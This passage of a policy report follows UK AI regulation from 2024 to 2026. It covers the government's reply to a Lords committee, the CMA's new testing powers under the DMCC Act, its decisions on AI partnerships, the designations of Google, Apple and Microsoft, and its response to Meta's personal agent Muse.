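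Donelan announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, and acknowledged that this would not fix everything. Shared equally among just the ten regulators in the committee's table, it would have come to £1 million each. The government was also considering more flexible pay for specialists. It promised a further update on the central teams in the spring but gave no staffing figure. She had also asked important regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, and Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, had written to the CMA in February. (Kemi Badenoch was the Business and Trade Secretary.)

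Donelan promised only to work with departments and regulators to review possible gaps in regulators' powers. She did not say whether the government accepted the case for standard audit powers, and did not respond on sanctions. Hayter had identified one gap six months earlier. The committee did not press the point at the time, and Lady Stowell's letter of 2 May does not mention audit powers or sanctions.

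In the November debate, Baroness Healy read the committee's recommendation on audit powers to Lord Vallance, but then asked how the government's planned AI bill would reduce uncertainty for developers, and whether this was part of the new Regulatory Innovation Office's job. Lord Vallance replied that the office would help regulators get the skills they needed. He said the bill would apply to the few companies developing the most advanced models, while existing regulators would continue to oversee the use of AI in their own sectors. He did not say whether those regulators would get new audit powers.

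### Audits and liability

The committee wanted accredited standards and auditing methods, so that private auditors could check AI systems much as they check company accounts, and regulators could draw on their expertise. It did not expect regulators to inspect every model themselves. The report cites Hayley Fletcher, who said that regulators' own audits and third-party audits were both important. The committee also warned that audits must not become "tick-box exercises".

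Donelan agreed that technical standards were important, but favoured an "industry-led model" for writing them, with other groups taking part. Companies have much of the necessary expertise, but they also have an interest in standards that they can easily meet and their competitors cannot. The committee had wanted proposed standards to go out for consultation for this reason. Donelan's response did not connect the industry-led model with this conflict of interest.

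On liability, the committee noted Ofcom's narrower position and recorded that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission believed they could act across the whole value chain. It left out Fletcher's similar claim for the CMA. The omission did not change the committee's conclusion that developers bore some responsibility for their models but that the extent was unclear. The committee asked the government to have the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, examine the question.

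The government did not agree to involve the Law Commission. Donelan said it was already consulting legal experts. She reported early findings that businesses could be responsible for risks from a model's development that they could neither understand nor reduce, and that the limits of existing laws and regulators' powers could make it hard to hold the developer to account. Fletcher had been more confident, but only about competition and consumer law. Donelan promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024. Labour took office before the update was due, and Lord Vallance did not discuss liability in the November debate.

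## The CMA's powers and its return to the committee, 2024 to 2026

The DMCC Bill became law on 24 May 2024, three weeks after the government replied to the committee. Will Hayter had said the CMA lacked the power to make a company test its own AI system. The Act gave the CMA that power, but only for one part of its work.

### What the CMA can now test

Under section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can send a company an "information notice" that requires it to generate information it does not already have. The CMA can use the notice to require the company to perform "a specified demonstration or test", or to change how it treats some or all of its users. This power covers the example Hayter gave in 2023, a test with prompts chosen by the CMA.

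Section 69 would also allow the controlled test in the earlier shopping assistant example. The CMA could even have the company give some real customers a version of the assistant that ignored ownership, then compare what the two groups bought.

The power applies more widely than Hayter had suggested. He had described tests on the systems of designated firms, but the CMA can send a notice to any "person" if it considers the information relevant. It could therefore require a test from a company it was still thinking of designating, or from a small developer whose results would make a useful comparison.

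The CMA can use a section 69 test only for its digital markets functions, such as deciding whether to designate a firm, setting a conduct requirement or checking that a firm is obeying one. It cannot use the test to investigate an ordinary abuse of dominance or a misleading advertisement, even by a designated firm. The Act therefore only partly closed the gap that Hayter had described in 2023.

Some supporting powers apply to fewer companies. If a designated firm ignores a notice, or a firm is under investigation for breaching the regime's rules, the CMA can demand access to the firm's premises, equipment and staff, and watch it carry out the test. The CMA cannot use this power on premises, equipment or people outside the UK, such as a developer's engineers in California. But it can demand access to information and services held abroad, and can do so remotely.

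The CMA can also appoint a "skilled person" to report on a firm that is designated or under investigation in the regime, and make the firm pay. Alternatively, the firm appoints the expert, but the CMA approves the choice and the terms. This comes close to the third-party audits the committee wanted, except that the CMA decides what the auditor examines.

The CMA's powers in ordinary competition cases grew less. *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (McQuail, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that the CMA can now demand information from companies overseas if they are under investigation or have a UK connection. Companies had gone to court to challenge its right to do this. The change will help the CMA get information from American AI developers, but it does not allow the CMA to order tests.

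The main change in consumer law was to enforcement. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken the law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new system by October 2026, including one into Microsoft. It had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April 2026. Schedule 17 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also allows courts to fine companies that ignore requests for information. The CMA still cannot order a test to help it prove a consumer case.

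### The AI partnerships

The CMA published an update to its foundation models review on 11 April 2024. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that partnerships with model developers would strengthen these companies' control over inputs such as computing power and their access to existing customers, two advantages it had identified in 2023. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the CMA had begun the work curious and now had "real concerns". The CMA also confirmed its principles for companies, cutting them from seven to six by merging flexibility into choice.

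Merger control was the most obvious tool for examining the partnerships. For the CMA to investigate, a deal must give the large company at least "material influence" over the developer's policy, which can happen with a small shareholding. The deal must also be big enough, measured by the developer's UK turnover or the companies' share of a UK market. The CMA must establish both before it can assess whether the deal harms competition.

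The CMA looked at five partnerships and took no action on any of them:

| Partnership | Decision | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | A merger, but with no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small on both turnover and market share |
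| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence, but had not moved from influence to control |

Four of the five cases therefore ended before the CMA assessed their effect on competition. The exception was Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that this amounted to a merger, so companies cannot avoid UK merger control simply by hiring a team instead of buying the company. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot was a weak competitor with few UK users.

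The OpenAI case took longest, about 15 months from the CMA's first request for comments. The CMA believed Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, so it examined whether Microsoft had since taken control. It concluded that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had become less reliant on it for computing power. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, said the decision should not be read as a clean bill of health for the partnership.

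These decisions are weak evidence that the partnerships were harmless. They also show that merger control was poorly suited to the concern raised in April 2024, because each review covers one deal and the concern was about the combined effect of many links. From January 2025, the DMCC Act gave the CMA another way to review deals by companies with large UK sales and market shares, even if the other company is small. This could matter in a case like Amazon's, but it would not have changed the outcome for Mistral, because the investor must still gain influence over the other company.

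### The session of 7 January 2025

Cardell and Hayter, by then the CMA's executive director for digital markets, gave evidence to the committee on 7 January 2025, six days after the new regime came into force. Lady Stowell was "slightly disappointed" that the CMA had not yet named its first targets. Cardell promised two designation investigations that month and a third about six months into the regime. The CMA would consider conduct requirements at the same time, so that rules could quickly follow a designation.

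Lord Knight asked how the CMA would stop a few wealthy companies from dominating AI, given the cost of computing power. Cardell replied that partnerships were "not inherently problematic" and could give smaller developers a route to market. If a large partner tried to lock a developer in or use its technology to shut out rivals, the CMA might use conduct requirements to prevent it. She described the April 2024 update as covering "potential areas of concern", milder language than she had used when the CMA published it.

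Hayter did not think market power in AI needed its own law. He said the DMCC Act did not mention AI or any other technology, and that its economic concepts were flexible enough to cover AI. This is a good argument about the scope of the new regime, but his answer left out the lack of testing powers in ordinary competition and consumer cases.

Hayter also raised regulatory capture without being asked. The CMA planned a "participative approach", in which it would discuss possible measures with the companies concerned before imposing them, and he said this must not mean "cosiness". The CMA would also consult competitors, business customers and consumer groups. It was publishing shorter summaries in plain English and staggering its deadlines so that small firms could take part. This was a more direct answer on capture within regulators than either government had given the committee, though it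 depended on the CMA's own conduct rather than on any outside check.

Baroness Wheatcroft doubted that "asking nicely" would work on companies that had used "every trick in the book" to avoid complying with similar EU rules. Hayter pointed to the CMA's power to impose large fines. Cardell added that moving too quickly could be the slowest route if a company won in court and the CMA had to start again.

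The CMA had continued to recruit. Hayter said it had about 100 technology, data and behavioural specialists, including business and financial analysts. In 2023 he had listed 32 data scientists, data engineers and technologists, but the two figures cover different groups. Cardell confirmed that the CMA was still subject to civil service pay rules and could not match pay at Ofcom or the Financial Conduct Authority.

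### The new chair

Lady Stowell had also asked whether ministers supported the CMA's approach to large technology companies, and Cardell described "good discussions" with them. Two weeks later, on 21 January, the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's mission of economic growth. In May 2025 ministers issued a "strategic steer" asking the CMA to make growth and investment central to its work.

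Critics argued that this weakened the CMA's independence. A chair who can lose the job over strategy has a reason to anticipate what ministers want, even though they cannot tell the CMA how to decide a case. Gurr had also worked for one of the companies the new regime might cover. City AM's *Growth mandate won't harm consumers, says competition watchdog* described Bokkerink as "ousted" for not supporting the growth agenda.

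Cardell told MPs she saw "no tension" between growth and the CMA's duties, because competition and consumer protection help the economy to grow. The government continued to describe the CMA as independent. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2025), Baroness Lloyd, a minister, said the government had given the CMA "significant powers" to deal with large technology firms. That is true, but the critics were concerned about whether the CMA would feel free to use those powers.

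The CMA's actions since then give some support to each side. It designated Google and Apple, and a committee of its board, not the chair alone, takes the main decisions in such cases. But it has several times accepted promises from companies where it could have sought binding rules. Either political pressure or a sensible preference for quick solutions might explain this.

The government chose Gurr for the permanent post, and the Business and Trade Committee questioned him on 24 February 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). In May, businesses and campaign groups published *An open letter to the UK Government* (2026), also addressed to Gurr and Cardell, which urged them to use the Act with more "speed and ambition". The letter appeared on the website of the Coalition for App Fairness, whose members want Apple and Google to loosen their control of app stores.

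### Google and Apple

On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having SMS in general search, where it handled more than 90% of UK searches. On 22 October the CMA designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms, which include operating systems, app stores and browsers. Designation lasts five years and does not mean a company has broken the law.

Google's search designation includes AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above ordinary results) and AI Mode (which answers questions in a conversation). It does not include Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, although the CMA said it would keep this under review. The mobile designations affect AI less directly. For example, developers of AI apps depend on the two app stores to reach customers.

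In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2024), the lawyer Tom Smith, who advises competitors of large technology firms, had warned about narrow definitions. He said the CMA could not write rules for activities outside a designation and would have to rely on a more limited principle about companies extending their power from one activity to another. The testing power is broader, since the CMA could require a test of Gemini if it needed the results to decide whether to designate Gemini.

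Baroness Keeley, who now chaired the committee, wrote to the CMA on 17 June 2026, and Cardell replied on 13 July. According to her letter for the CMA, it had imposed three conduct requirements on Google's search business in June:

- Publishers can stop Google from using their content in AI search features such as AI Overviews.
- Google must rank search results more fairly and be more open about how it does so.
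- Users can transfer their search data to authorised third parties.

The first of these dealt with a problem the committee had raised in January 2025, when Lord Hall asked what the CMA would do about technology firms using their dominance to obtain data for AI. Hayter said the CMA was talking to publishers but had not recently gathered formal evidence. Seventeen months later the CMA had a binding rule, which Cardell agreed was the first of its kind in the world.

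The rule gives publishers control over their content but does not require Google to pay for it. The CMA expects publishers to negotiate better deals now that they can refuse to let Google use it. That may work for a large newspaper whose absence would make Google's answers noticeably worse, but a small website has less to bargain with. Cardell wrote that the CMA would monitor payments and consider further measures if publishers did not get "a fair exchange of value".

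Fair ranking matters for AI as well. Steve Thomas of the price comparison service Kelkoo had told the committee in 2024 that an AI-written answer might show shoppers a single result and hide alternatives like his. Kelkoo was suing Google at the time, so he was not a neutral witness, but the CMA also warned in its principles against companies favouring their own products. The data rule partly implements another of those principles, choice, because a rival service could use a customer's search history to offer more relevant answers.

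On mobile platforms, the CMA first accepted commitments from Apple and Google to change their app store processes, and said it would publish its findings on their progress. On 30 June it began consulting on draft requirements that would let app developers deal with their customers outside the app stores. In cloud computing, it was checking whether Amazon and Microsoft had kept promises they made in March to give customers more choice.

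### Microsoft and personal AI agents

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would designate Microsoft in business software. The CMA published the responses on 2 December and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* that the CMA is looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at the position of competitors to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The CMA's 2023 review had warned about this kind of bundling.

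In the designation case, the CMA can require Microsoft to test Copilot before it has designated anything, but it cannot do so in its separate consumer law investigation into the company.

The same limit applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said companies selling agents must explain the risks clearly, give customers easy control over what an agent can do, and avoid surprises in their terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had told the CMA about the launch in advance and made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussion.

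The CMA also promised to review closely how Muse "functions in practice". It can test the agent, ask Meta for information and collect complaints through an online form it set up with other regulators. But an agent's behaviour depends on the accounts and permissions each customer gives it, so a few tests by CMA staff may miss serious problems.

### The committee's forecast

Muse also fits one of the more speculative ideas in the 2024 report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which mentioned the possibility of a highly capable personal assistant that could work independently across different services. The committee's three-year forecast runs to early 2027, and such assistants arrived within that period.

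The committee made no firm prediction about concentration. It noted that many leading AI laboratories had started outside the large technology companies, but that the market showed signs of consolidating. In late 2026 the three laboratories it had named as leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still led the market. They compete hard with one another and none has taken over, but no newcomer has displaced them. Two of the three took investment and computing power from larger technology companies, the kind of link that worried the CMA in April 2024.

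The committee was more definite about open access models. It expected them to multiply and improve, but thought they were unlikely to outclass the best closed models across a broad set of tests within three years. This has been right so far, though the gap has been small at times. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available model in mathematics and programming. By late 2026 the best open models were still somewhat behind the best closed ones, though good enough for many businesses. A British company building on them has more choice of model than in 2023, but may still need Google's search results or Apple's app store to reach its customers.
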